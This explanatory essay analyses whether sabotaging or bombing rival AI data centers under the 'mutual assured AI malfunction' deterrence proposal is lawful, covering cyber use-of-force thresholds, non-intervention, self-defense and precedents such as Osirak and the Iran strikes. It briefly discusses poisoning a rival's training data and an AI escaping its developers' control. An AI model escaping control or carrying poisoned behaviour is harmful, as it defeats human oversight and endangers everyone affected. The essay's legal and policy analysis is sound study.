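# The Legality of Sabotaging or Striking Rival AI Data Centers under the MAIM Proposal

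## What the MAIM proposal says and which laws apply to it

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed system of deterrence in which states competing to build advanced artificial intelligence don't bid for AI dominance because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named the system after mutual assured destruction (MAD) in nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of the AI company Scale AI when the paper appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes deterrence as one of three parts of the strategy, along with nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists) and economic and military competitiveness.

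The sabotage described in the MAIM proposal ranges from secret interference to bombing data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. International law limits what one state may do to another in peacetime, and it forbids threats of force as well as force itself. A government that relied on such threats would therefore need a legal basis for them even if it never attacked.

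### The argument

The case for MAIM begins with the premise that a state could threaten the survival of every rival if it built and kept control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks gave examples on the Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025). A superintelligent system might design a missile shield that works, or find ways to track submarines. Other nuclear powers could then no longer count on being able to strike back after a nuclear attack, and MAD depends on that ability.

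If the state instead lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, including the state itself. Rivals thus have reason to fear the project whether or not the state keeps control, and promises of good behavior do little to reassure them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use.

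"Superintelligence Strategy" warns most about an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. In a podcast, Hendrycks gives the example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 world-class artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. A small lead could become overwhelming before anyone else caught up.

Rivals also have the means to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and too hot to hide easily underground. They call security at most laboratories lax and the supply chain for the best chips fragile. A state could fix these weaknesses, but only slowly, and it would lose ground in the race by doing so.

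*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will sabotage a threatening AI project because they have the motive and the means, and that states expecting sabotage will hold back from starting one. Critics particularly dispute the second claim. The legal questions arise as soon as one government threatens sabotage, whether or not the threat deters anyone.

### The escalation ladder and the stabilizing measures

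Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack", and they rank hostile acts from mildest to gravest on an escalation ladder. The lowest step is espionage, in which a state finds out what its rival is building. The second is covert sabotage, in which the state spoils the work without admitting it. The third is overt cyberattack, in which the damage is visible and the attacker no longer depends on secrecy. The fourth is kinetic strikes, which are missile or bomb attacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. At the top, the conflict spreads to broader hostilities that need not involve AI.

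The ladder is meant as a means of communication. A state that starts low and climbs step by step shows its rival how seriously it takes the project and what may come next. Hendrycks and Khoja add that early, mild interventions can convey where a red line lies when talks have failed to do so. (A red line is an activity that a state says, or lets others understand, will provoke a response.)

Hendrycks and colleagues describe kinetic strikes as "likely unnecessary", and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the podcast, because milder means would do. That judgment holds only while milder means work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the whole deterrent would depend on the threat of missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to granting this. They write that if a rival hardened its project and refused all negotiation,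 other states "could then justifiably consider sober next steps", which they do not name. The legality of a strike therefore matters to the proposal, even though Hendrycks and colleagues hope that nobody will need one.

The MAIM proposal includes several measures meant to keep the standoff from becoming a war. It says states should explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance, so that a limited act of sabotage is not mistaken for the start of a general attack. They should also build data centers far from cities. Hendrycks compares this to "city avoidance" in nuclear planning, the later practice of preferring military bases to population centers as targets, and notes that an attack on a power plant causes far more trouble if the plant also serves a city.

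The MAIM proposal also recommends that states open their data centers to inspection, so that governments need not rely only on spies to judge whether a rival's project is dangerous. Hendrycks cites the precedent of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed mutual inspection to steady their relations. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections as possible tools. Better information would let states spare data centers that only serve consumers and reserve the threat for projects that aim at superintelligence.

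Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend that states avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that others could read as a drastic escalation, which means each side would deliberately stay somewhat vulnerable.

### Forecast or advice

Hendrycks and colleagues state that they are describing a dynamic between states, not advocating attacks. Hendrycks likewise told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China already thought in these terms. The proposal's wording has also softened. In the launch post of 5 March 2025, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Hendrycks wrote that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects. In the April revision of the paper, they "may threaten to sabotage" them.

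Yet the paper also advises states to expand their ability to launch cyberattacks on threatening AI projects. In the podcast, Hendrycks said it would make sense for the United States to develop such attacks on data centers and nearby power plants, so that its deterrent would be credible and it would not have to resort to anything more hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, writing that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation on their own. That is a judgment about what states may rightly do, and it is hard to read as a forecast.

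Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims that are often conflated. Descriptive MAIM is the prediction that threats or acts of sabotage will stop any country from building superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the view that this is the safest likely path and that people should try to bring it about. Delaney concludes that the original MAIM paper defended both, which seems right. The paper can consistently reject attacks and still recommend preparing for them, as nuclear strategists have long done. But a deterrent works only if the other side believes the attack would come, and a government that took the advice would have to be ready to carry it out. Delaney lists contingency plans for war among the policies that might suit a supporter of normative MAIM.

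The law matters whether the paper is read as a forecast or as advice. If it is only a forecast, how the law classifies the sabotage still affects what happens next, because a grave enough attack gives the victim a right to respond with force and gives its allies a right to join in if the victim asks them. If it is advice, officials who follow it will have to justify their threats to other governments and to their own lawyers. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to become easy because they think norms will adapt once security officials understand what is at stake. They may be right, but an expected change in the law does not make anything legal today.

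### The rules on force

The basic rule is Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter, which forbids member states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or independence. The article does not mention possessing the means of attack, so a government does not breach it merely by building up its cyber forces. It may breach the article if it uses those forces, or threatens to, in a way that amounts to force.

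The leading judgment on these rules is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which the International Court of Justice ruled on American support for the contra rebels in Nicaragua and on direct American attacks there. The Court held that the ban on force also exists as customary law, the unwritten law that states create through consistent practice they regard as binding. It found that the attacks on Nicaraguan ports and oil installations were an unlawful use of force and violated Nicaragua's territorial sovereignty. An attack can therefore break the rule even if its target is not military, which is relevant to privately owned data centers.

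Three exceptions could in principle make force on another state's territory lawful.

Consent is the simplest legal justification. A government may invite another state to act on its soil, but the International Court of Justice held in the *Nicaragua* case that an opposition group's invitation is not enough. Consent would cover the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but it is of little use to a state that wants to sabotage an unwilling rival.

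The Security Council can also authorize force. It must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then approve military action under Article 42 if milder measures would be inadequate. Both decisions need nine of fifteen votes and the agreement of all five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on force, so Washington or Beijing could veto a resolution against its own AI project.

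The remaining possible justification is self-defense. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Both parties in the *Nicaragua* case accepted that the response must be necessary and proportionate. The defending state must also report its actions to the Council immediately. The Court treated a missing report as a sign that a state may not have believed it was acting in self-defense. A government can hardly file that report while keeping its sabotage secret.

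MAIM fits Article 51 of the UN Charter less easily than nuclear deterrence does. Article 51 allows self-defense if an armed attack occurs, and under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after such an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM is preemptive, with states disrupting a project they see as an imminent threat before anyone has attacked them. They still call this self-defense, and argue that others could consider the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence an act of war. But "act of war" is not the test in Article 51, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice expressly left open whether a state may respond to an attack that is imminent but has not begun.

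Not every use of force is an armed attack. The Court distinguished "the most grave forms" of force, which count as armed attacks, from less grave ones by their scale and effects. A state that sends troops or armed bands across a border may commit an armed attack, but a mere frontier incident is not one. Supplying weapons to rebels may be an unlawful use of force, but the Court held that it is not an armed attack. A state can therefore suffer unlawful force without gaining a right of self-defense under Article 51.

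This gap affects both sides of a maiming attack. An attacker that claims self-defense has to show that its rival's AI project amounts to an armed attack or something the law treats the same way. The victim has to judge whether the sabotage was grave enough to allow it to respond with force. The legal categories need not match the rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, because secrecy does not determine how grave an operation is. A covert operation that wrecked a power plant could be graver than an open one that halted a computer for a day. Sabotage too mild to count as force may still break the rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself.

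All these rules belong to *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may resort to force. A separate body of law, the law of armed conflict, governs how states may use force, from the first strike onward. It binds both sides equally, whoever is to blame for the war. Attackers may aim only at military objectives, and they must call off an attack if they expect it to harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage.

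A strike has to satisfy both the law on resorting to force and the law of armed conflict. Even a state with the right to use force could not bomb a data center that was a purely civilian object. Choosing a remote, empty target and sparing consumer services would help an attacker comply with the law of armed conflict, but would not give it the right to attack.

Each rung of the ladder raises its own legal question:

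| Rung | Legal question |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Does spying on a rival's AI project break international law in itself? |
| Covert sabotage | Does the interference violate the rival's sovereignty or the rule of non-intervention, and could any earlier wrong by the rival excuse it? |
| Overt cyberattack | How much damage turns a cyberattack into a use of force, or into an armed attack? |
| Kinetic strike | Can a state claim self-defense before its rival has attacked anyone, and is the data center or power plant a lawful target? |
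| Broader hostilities | Which side, if either, is acting in self-defense, and does each attack comply with the law of armed conflict? |

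## Sabotage that stops short of force

### When a cyber operation counts as force

A state that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project without bombing it would probably hack the project's computers. When such operations first drew attention in the late 1990s, lawyers were unsure whether the ban on force in Article 2(4) covered them, since nobody fires a shot or crosses a border. Lawyers no longer doubt that it can. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, reviewed governments' published positions and found none that denies it. Every government that has addressed the question also judges an operation by its consequences rather than by the tool used.

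Lawyers measure the consequences by their "scale and effects". The International Court of Justice used that phrase to identify armed attacks, and the *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial but influential guide to the law of cyber operations, extends it to all uses of force. Under the manual's test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. Operations that cause injury or serious physical damage clearly qualify. Poland gives the example of permanent and significant damage to a power plant. The United States holds that a cyberattack is a use of force if it causes the kind of physical damage a bomb or missile would.

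The test gives much less guidance when an operation causes no physical damage. The Tallinn experts listed factors that governments would probably weigh, such as how severe and immediate the effects are, how deeply the operation intrudes, and whether it has a military character. Severity is the only factor that can be decisive by itself. Schmitt and Pakkam think a highly invasive operation that causes mere inconvenience would probably not count as force. France accepts that an operation can be force without damaging anything. Italy does not rule this out when essential services stop, according to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a page in an online legal toolkit from a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. The Netherlands leaves the question open for "a very serious financial or economic impact", and Norway mentions digital sabotage of a country's banks. Losing months of training would badly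 hurt an AI company, but it would be far less severe than the failure of a national banking system.

The same threshold applies to threats, which are central to MAIM. Slovenia's government, in a 2026 position paper, treats a threatened cyber operation as a threat of force if the operation itself would be a use of force. On that view, a government could threaten to corrupt a rival's training data without breaching Article 2(4), but it could not threaten to burn out the rival's chips.

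### Corrupted data and wrecked machines

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI projects to Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that destroyed centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. That physical damage should make Stuxnet easy to classify as force. Michael Schmitt, who led the Tallinn project, told The Washington Times in 2013 that its experts unanimously called Stuxnet an act of force, though they disagreed about whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack. But no state has called it force, according to a 2024 post by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*.

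States' silence about Stuxnet matters because customary law comes from states, and experts can only interpret it. But the silence is weak evidence that Stuxnet was lawful. Iran may have had reasons not to announce that it had suffered an act of force. In 2020 its armed forces declared that cyber operations causing grave and widespread material damage count as force, and many other governments have since adopted tests that Stuxnet would seem to meet. A government that planned to wreck AI chips remotely should expect others to call it force, even though they stayed silent about Stuxnet.

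Corn and Jensen's post condenses their book chapter *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), on whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data behind China's AI development. China's mass collection of data gives it an advantage because AI systems learn from enormous datasets. An attacker can skew what a system learns by slipping misleading examples into its training set, a technique called data poisoning, while every machine keeps running. Corn and Jensen think that data poisoning is unlikely to amount to force, and they expect the same of most cyber operations, even ones that disrupt their targets. If the sabotage isn't force, the United States would not need to argue self-defense.

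Corn and Jensen then looked for other rules and found none that bans cyber sabotage as such, just as they know of none that bans espionage as such. Peacetime sabotage has a long history. In the early 1980s, for example, the United States arranged for the Soviet Union to receive doctored software, which eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. Corn and Jensen accept that some operations against China's data could be unlawful intervention, depending on where the data came from and how much it mattered to AI development at the time. But they conclude that carefully built tools could slow China down without breaking any rule, though they say they are not advocating this.

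Corn and Jensen's conclusion is hard to apply to MAIM because purpose matters a great deal in the law of intervention. They were writing about a state that quietly holds back a competitor, while MAIM's sabotage is meant to change the competitor's mind.

### Sabotage as coercion

In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held that an intervention breaches the rule of non-intervention if it is coercive and concerns a matter reserved to the target state (its *domaine réservé*). The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) quotes the Court's examples of reserved matters: a state's choice of political, economic, social and cultural system, and its foreign policy.

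Whether to develop advanced AI also looks like a reserved matter, because it is a decision about a country's economy and defense and no general treaty forbids it. But private companies run many of the largest projects, and a company's decision to train a bigger model is not obviously a decision of the state. Corn and Jensen say that private ownership of the data may make a difference. MAIM, however, is aimed at governments, which rivals expect to restrain their own companies. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a worked example about a power grid, suggests that the aim of an operation can matter more than its target. If attackers cut power to private homes to make the government change how it treated an ethnic minority, the operation would still concern a reserved matter.

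Governments differ on how broadly they define coercion. Slovenia requires that the intervening state intend to change the target state's behavior. Suella Braverman argued for a broader definition in *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech she gave as UK Attorney General. She said that depriving a state of its freedom of control over a matter reserved to it can be coercion, even if nobody can identify a specific act the state was forced to take.

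If an intelligence agency secretly degrades a rival's model and the rival never finds out, the sabotage is hard to call coercion on Slovenia's definition, because the rival's government has not been pressured to decide anything. Braverman's definition might cover it. Under MAIM, the saboteur damages the project to make the rival abandon it, and uses the escalation ladder to show that worse will follow otherwise. That looks like coercion on either definition. This is an inference from the general test, and Corn and Jensen, who wrote before MAIM was proposed, do not draw it.

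If the inference is right, MAIM sabotage is harder to defend legally when it is used to deter, because the message that may deter a rival is also evidence of coercion. Sabotage that nobody notices has a better legal case, but it cannot deter anyone. The Tallinn experts hold that a coercive operation breaks the rule even if the target refuses to give in.

A defender of MAIM could answer that a project that endangers every country is no longer one country's own business. This is a strong moral argument, but under the law a state normally loses its free choice over a matter by accepting obligations about it, and states have accepted no general obligation to refrain from building superintelligence.

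### Whether intrusion alone is unlawful

Sabotage that coerces nobody may still violate the target state's sovereignty, which is its exclusive authority over its own territory. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can break or only a principle that underlies other rules. The United Kingdom treats it as a principle, and said in a 2021 statement that sovereignty does not by itself create any specific ban on cyber conduct beyond the ban on intervention.

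Most NATO members that had published positions by early 2026 treat sovereignty as a rule in its own right, according to a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu summarized in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. The United Kingdom disagrees, with some support from the United States. Corn and Jensen's conclusion that careful sabotage need not break any rule therefore depends on a view of sovereignty that most of these governments reject.

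The states that do recognize a rule disagree about how serious an operation must be to break it, as the national statements collected in CCDCOE's *Sovereignty* show. France has one of the lowest thresholds and regards any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems as a breach. China's 2021 statement lists unauthorized penetration of another state's networks among the acts that may violate sovereignty. Canada, in 2022, required significant harmful effects and said that an operation that only forces the victim to reboot or reinstall an operating system would probably not qualify. Germany also excludes negligible effects, but accepts that a substantial software fault might be enough even if no hardware breaks. Slovenia counts even a temporary loss of function as a violation if the attacker intended it.

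Data poisoning fits these tests badly because the data center's computers still work but produce a worse model. Under Canada's test there may be nothing to repair, while Germany might treat the spoiled software as a serious enough impairment. France would consider the break-in itself a breach, regardless of its effects.

Governments also disagree about plain espionage. Canada says cyber espionage does not breach sovereignty, whereas Brazil considers intercepting telecommunications a breach even when it does not amount to intervention. A state that only spies on a rival's AI project has a better legal position than one that sabotages it, but not every government would accept that position.

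### Two possible excuses

A state can sometimes justify an otherwise unlawful act that falls short of force, usually as a countermeasure. A countermeasure is meant to make another state stop breaking international law, so it is available only if that state is breaking it. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI research is in most cases not an unlawful intervention against the United States. Merely building AI does not seem to break any other rule.

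If the rival had committed another unlawful act, such as damaging the other state's data centers, the injured state could take countermeasures, but only to make the rival stop, and in proportion to the injury. It could not use the incident to justify ending the rival's AI program for good. The Government of Slovenia adds that countermeasures must be reversible as far as possible and that a state should normally give notice first. Notice would ruin a covert operation, but both Slovenia and the United Kingdom allow exceptions.

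A treaty could supply the missing unlawful act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence. A party that broke such a treaty would expose itself to countermeasures, but a state that never signed it would not be in breach. The draft's notes also keep narrowly targeted airstrikes available as a last resort, but these could not qualify as countermeasures, which may not involve force.

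Under current law, countermeasures are more useful to the victim of sabotage than to the saboteur. If the sabotage was unlawful, the victim could lawfully disrupt the saboteur's AI project until the sabotage stopped, as long as the disruption was proportionate and did not amount to force.

A state can plead necessity even if no other state has wronged it first. It may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. Germany's 2021 statement in CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* accepts that the plea can be available, in narrow circumstances, when countermeasures and self-defense are not. The Czech Republic's 2024 statement in the same collection limits the plea to exceptional cases in which the peril is clearly established and there is no other real way to deal with it. Necessity cannot excuse force, because the ban on force is a peremptory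 norm, a rule so fundamental that the law of state responsibility allows no such excuse for breaking it.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival's sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. If they are right about the danger, it is grave. Imminence is harder to show, especially for the early and mild interventions they favor, because at that stage the rival may be years from success. The saboteur would also have to explain why sanctions, negotiations or the inspections in the MAIM proposal could not have worked. It would have to avoid seriously harming any essential interest of the target, which might well include the target's security.

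A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. This is a particular problem for the United States and China, the countries most likely to rely on MAIM, because each would have to argue that its own part in the AI race had not helped create the danger it wanted to remove. The plea would better suit a state that was not racing and that acted only after talks had failed, against an intelligence recursion already under way, but such a state might lack the means to carry out sabotage.

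### One training run, sabotaged three ways

Suppose a company is training a model that a foreign government believes could begin an intelligence recursion. The government's hackers alter the training data, and the model comes out much weaker than the company expected. No equipment breaks and nobody loses power. The operation is very unlikely to count as force. It would breach sovereignty under France's view of the law, would not under Britain's, and might under Germany's. It would be unlawful intervention if the government did it to make its rival abandon the project, but secrecy would make that purpose hard to prove. A long campaign carries more legal risk than a single operation, because Slovenia holds that the combined consequences of a series of cyber operations can reach the level of an armed attack.

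Hackers could instead shut off the data center's electricity. If they do no physical damage, the legal result is close to that of the blackout in CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, which leaves many households without electricity for days. The scenario's legal analysis finds it doubtful that the blackout is force and controversial whether it violates sovereignty. The case for unlawful intervention is stronger than with poisoned data. Braverman named disabling power generation as an example of what the rule against intervention could forbid, and a visible shutdown puts more obvious pressure on the government. The attacker would also have to repeat the shutdown, or threaten to, to stop the project for long, because developers save their progress during training and the company could resume once power returned.

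Whether cutting power to a data center counts as force depends heavily on what else uses the same electricity. If the attack also cut off hospitals and patients died, it would probably count as force, even if the attacker only meant to shut down the data center. Slovenia considers deliberate targeting of critical infrastructure a useful sign that an operation has reached the level of force.

Finally, suppose the foreign government destroys the chips. Ruining a large part of the data center is force under the tests that governments have published, whether malicious code overheats the chips or a missile hits the building. It also violates sovereignty, at least for governments that recognize such a rule, and it is coercive intervention if the aim is to make the rival give up. Neither countermeasures nor necessity can excuse it.

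It is less certain that the destruction is also an armed attack. Slovenia would treat it as one if the damage to property was significant, but the Tallinn experts could not agree on whether Stuxnet qualified. The United States, unlike most of its allies, does not distinguish between a use of force and an armed attack, according to the survey that ComplexDiscovery summarizes. It could therefore claim a right of self-defense after an attack on American chips that other governments would consider too minor. The attacker's only realistic justification for destroying the chips would also be self-defense.

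## Whether a strike could count as self-defense

### The argument from Hendrycks and Khoja

Hendrycks and Khoja claim self-defense in their reply to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND, who had called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that the state threatening its project is trying to keep a balance of power. They call such a threat proportionate because complete power could free the rival from the fear of nuclear retaliation. They support their prediction that norms will adapt by pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

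A government lawyer who wanted to turn the MAIM proposal into a legal argument for a strike would have to show that the rival's project amounts to an armed attack or will lead to one, that the attack is imminent, that only force can stop it, and that the strike uses no more force than needed. The lawyer could cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the Court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in self-defense when its survival was at stake. But the Court was considering which weapons a state may use in self-defense. It did not say that fear for survival creates a right of self-defense where nobody has attacked.

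### Building a capability and attacking with it

In a Lieber Institute post that addresses the first step of this argument, Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States, which rules out self-defense as a response. They were discussing ordinary AI research. Superintelligence would greatly raise the stakes, but a state training it would still only be acquiring a capability.

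The lawyer would therefore have to argue from what the rival might do with superintelligence. Using it to disable another country's nuclear forces would very probably be an armed attack. But the rival might also achieve the "total dominance" that Hendrycks and Khoja fear without using force, by growing so rich that everyone else had to follow its wishes.

The claim to self-defense is weakest if the rival loses control of its AI by accident, because the rival has then arguably attacked no one. Yet this danger, as Hendrycks and Khoja observe, would alarm even the developer's own allies. One could answer that an armed attack need not be anyone's fault, so a missile launched by a machine's mistake may count as much as one launched on a general's order. That argument works for a system acting on the state's behalf, but an AI that has escaped its developers looks more like an armed group operating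 from the state's territory. The United States claims a right to strike such groups where the local government is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Many lawyers dispute this, and a training run that might go wrong falls far short of an attack by an armed group. The plea of necessity suits accidents better, but it cannot excuse force.

### How close the attack must be

On the strictest reading of Article 51, a state must wait until an attack has begun. Many lawyers would let it act slightly earlier, relying on the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that self-defense requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

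Michael Schmitt proposed a looser test in 2003 and applies it to Iran in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under his test, a state may strike first in the "last window of opportunity" if the enemy is able to attack, has irrevocably committed itself to attacking, and will soon be too strong or too well hidden to stop. If any of these conditions is missing, Schmitt calls the strike preventive, and he sees no legal basis for it without the Security Council's approval.

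Few governments have endorsed Schmitt's test. *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025), a reply on the law blog Opinio Juris, lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and probably Israel in favor. The 120 states of the Non-Aligned Movement are opposed; their ministers declared in 2019 that Article 51 is restrictive and should not be reinterpreted. The test therefore looks more like a proposal from a few powerful states than settled law.

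The US National Security Strategy of 2002 went further, arguing that a greater threat makes a stronger case for acting early, even if nobody knows when or where the enemy will attack. In 2004 a high-level panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General replied that a state with good arguments for preventive force should take them to the Security Council, because letting one state act alone on such grounds would mean letting every state do so. Going to the Council would be little help against an AI project in a country with a veto. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, the US government has never adopted preventive self-defense as a legal theory.

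The MAIM paper uses the term "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja write of preemption. They may not have meant either word in its legal sense, but "preventive" is the accurate one for most of the cases they discuss.

The three tests give different answers as a rival's project advances:

| The rival's activity | *Caroline* formula | Last window of opportunity | 2002 preventive doctrine |
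|---|---|---|---|
| Building a large data center | Fails | Fails | Arguable if the rival seems hostile |
| Running an intelligence recursion | Fails | Probably fails, for lack of a decision to attack | Probably passes |
| Issuing an ultimatum backed by superintelligence | Passes if an attack is about to follow | Passes if the ultimatum threatens an armed attack | Passes |

The recursion is the hardest case. The window may be closing, since a rival that waits could face a finished superintelligence. But Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the step from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They argue from this that other states would have time to intervene. Those states would also have time to deliberate, and the *Caroline* formula permits force only when there is no time to deliberate.

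Schmitt's test also requires that the enemy have the capability to attack, which a recursion in progress has not yet produced. In the Iran post, Schmitt relaxed this condition to cover a capability the enemy will probably acquire in the near term, at least if the weapon is nuclear and the enemy could soon put it out of reach. Opinio Juris asks whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year, and whether the same allowance covers other destructive weapons. If the term covers several weeks and the allowance extends to other weapons, a recursion within weeks of success might qualify.

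A claim of self-defense would still lack evidence that the rival had decided to attack. Schmitt inferred Iran's intentions from its leaders' decades of calls for Israel's destruction, and argued that whoever makes such threats should bear the risk that others believe them. AI companies planning a recursion have made no comparable threats. Hendrycks and Khoja instead point out that rivals cannot trust one another's assurances. That distrust is reasonable, but it does not show that anyone has decided to attack.

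The law is clearest in the case of the ultimatum. If a government threatens to destroy foreign cities by morning, the threatened states need not wait for the attack before striking. But a strike may be least useful by then, because a state with superintelligence might be able to stop the missiles fired at it. Schmitt thinks it absurd to make a state "take the first hit" when it could have defended itself earlier. *Opinio Juris* answers that an absurd rule can still be the law, though it grants his view some force where an attack is about to happen.

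### Last resort, proof and the size of the stakes

Force in self-defense must also be necessary, meaning that peaceful alternatives have failed or plainly would fail. Besides seeking inspections or talks, a government could cut off the rival's supply of chips, which Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could do for months or years. If they are right, a government that had not tried this would have difficulty arguing that a missile strike was its last resort.

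Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival would amply confirm its "belligerent intentions" by hardening its project and refusing all negotiation. That would help show that diplomacy had failed. But a state is allowed to guard its own buildings and turn away foreign inspectors. Just Security argues that failing to reach a satisfactory deal with Iran creates no right of self-defense without an actual or imminent armed attack, and the same applies here.

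The state claiming self-defense also has to prove its case. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice found that the evidence that Iran had mined an American warship was suggestive but not conclusive, and it rejected the American claim. That dispute concerned an explosion that had already happened, whereas a government that bombed a data center would have to prove what an unfinished AI would be able to do and how its owners meant to use it, using whatever intelligence it had gathered.

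Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity*, would change the law to let AI systems forecast grave threats and act against them years in advance. They accept that the law does not generally permit this now, and that force is almost impossible to justify as a last resort when the threat is so far off.

Destroying one remote data center and then stopping might satisfy the requirement of proportionality, which in the law on resorting to force limits a response to what is needed to avert the attack. Schmitt thought Israel's choice of Iranian targets in 2025 clearly met this requirement. But a rich country can rebuild, and repeated bombing to prevent that would be much harder to defend.

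Expected value is a poor test of whether a strike counts as self-defense. Even a 1% chance of human extinction seems to outweigh the certain loss of some buildings and chips, but that reasoning would justify bombing almost any frontier AI project, including the attacker's own. It also leaves out the chance that the strike itself starts a nuclear war. Schmitt accepts a modest version, in which a state facing an existential threat gets more leeway over when to act. Davit Khachatryan, in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, objects that force against anticipated capabilities has "no limiting principle" if the attacker alone assesses them. Khachatryan was writing about Iran, where inspectors could at least partly measure the nuclear program, and the objection is stronger for a technology that nobody has built.

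### Osirak and Iran

In 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before it was operational, and called this anticipatory self-defense. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. According to Just Security, the United States explained its vote in favor by saying one state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another is not a sufficient basis for defensive force, which contradicts the central step in Hendrycks and Khoja's argument.

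On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program and military leadership, and on 21 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. In its letter to the Security Council, Israel referred to an "existential and imminent threat" but did not expressly invoke self-defense or Article 51, as Just Security noted.

Israel's case had real strengths. The day before the attack, the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its obligations to cooperate with nuclear inspectors, and Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024. But American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and another round of talks was two days away. Schmitt concluded that the strikes failed the traditional test of imminence and that lawyers could reasonably argue either way under the looser test. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's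 Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends the strikes as a response to an imminent attack. *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran*, also from the institute, finds that they were not self-defense even on a broad view of imminence. The second reading is more convincing because Iran had no nuclear weapon and there was no open sign that it was preparing to use one.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, on a much larger scale, and killed its supreme leader. Secretary of State Marco Rubio at first described the attack as preemption. By April the US government was instead arguing, in the State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), that the war was the latest round of a conflict that had never ended. The document says the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". Just Security objects that the document identifies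 no Iranian attack since June 2025, and that President Trump had publicly declared the 2025 war over.

In a footnote to its statement, the State Department says that the last effective chance to protect a population from nuclear attack by a "rogue regime" would, in practice, come before the regime obtains the weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja could defend MAIM with almost the same argument about superintelligence. But the government's main argument was about past Iranian attacks, and a rival AI project would have no such history.

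Governments reacted more mildly to the 2026 strikes on Iran than they had to the 1981 strike. Most members of the Security Council did not explicitly condemn the 2026 strikes, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part, while Canada and Australia supported the United States in acting to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Russia denounced "armed aggression" and China called for respect for Iran's sovereignty, according to L'Orient Today.

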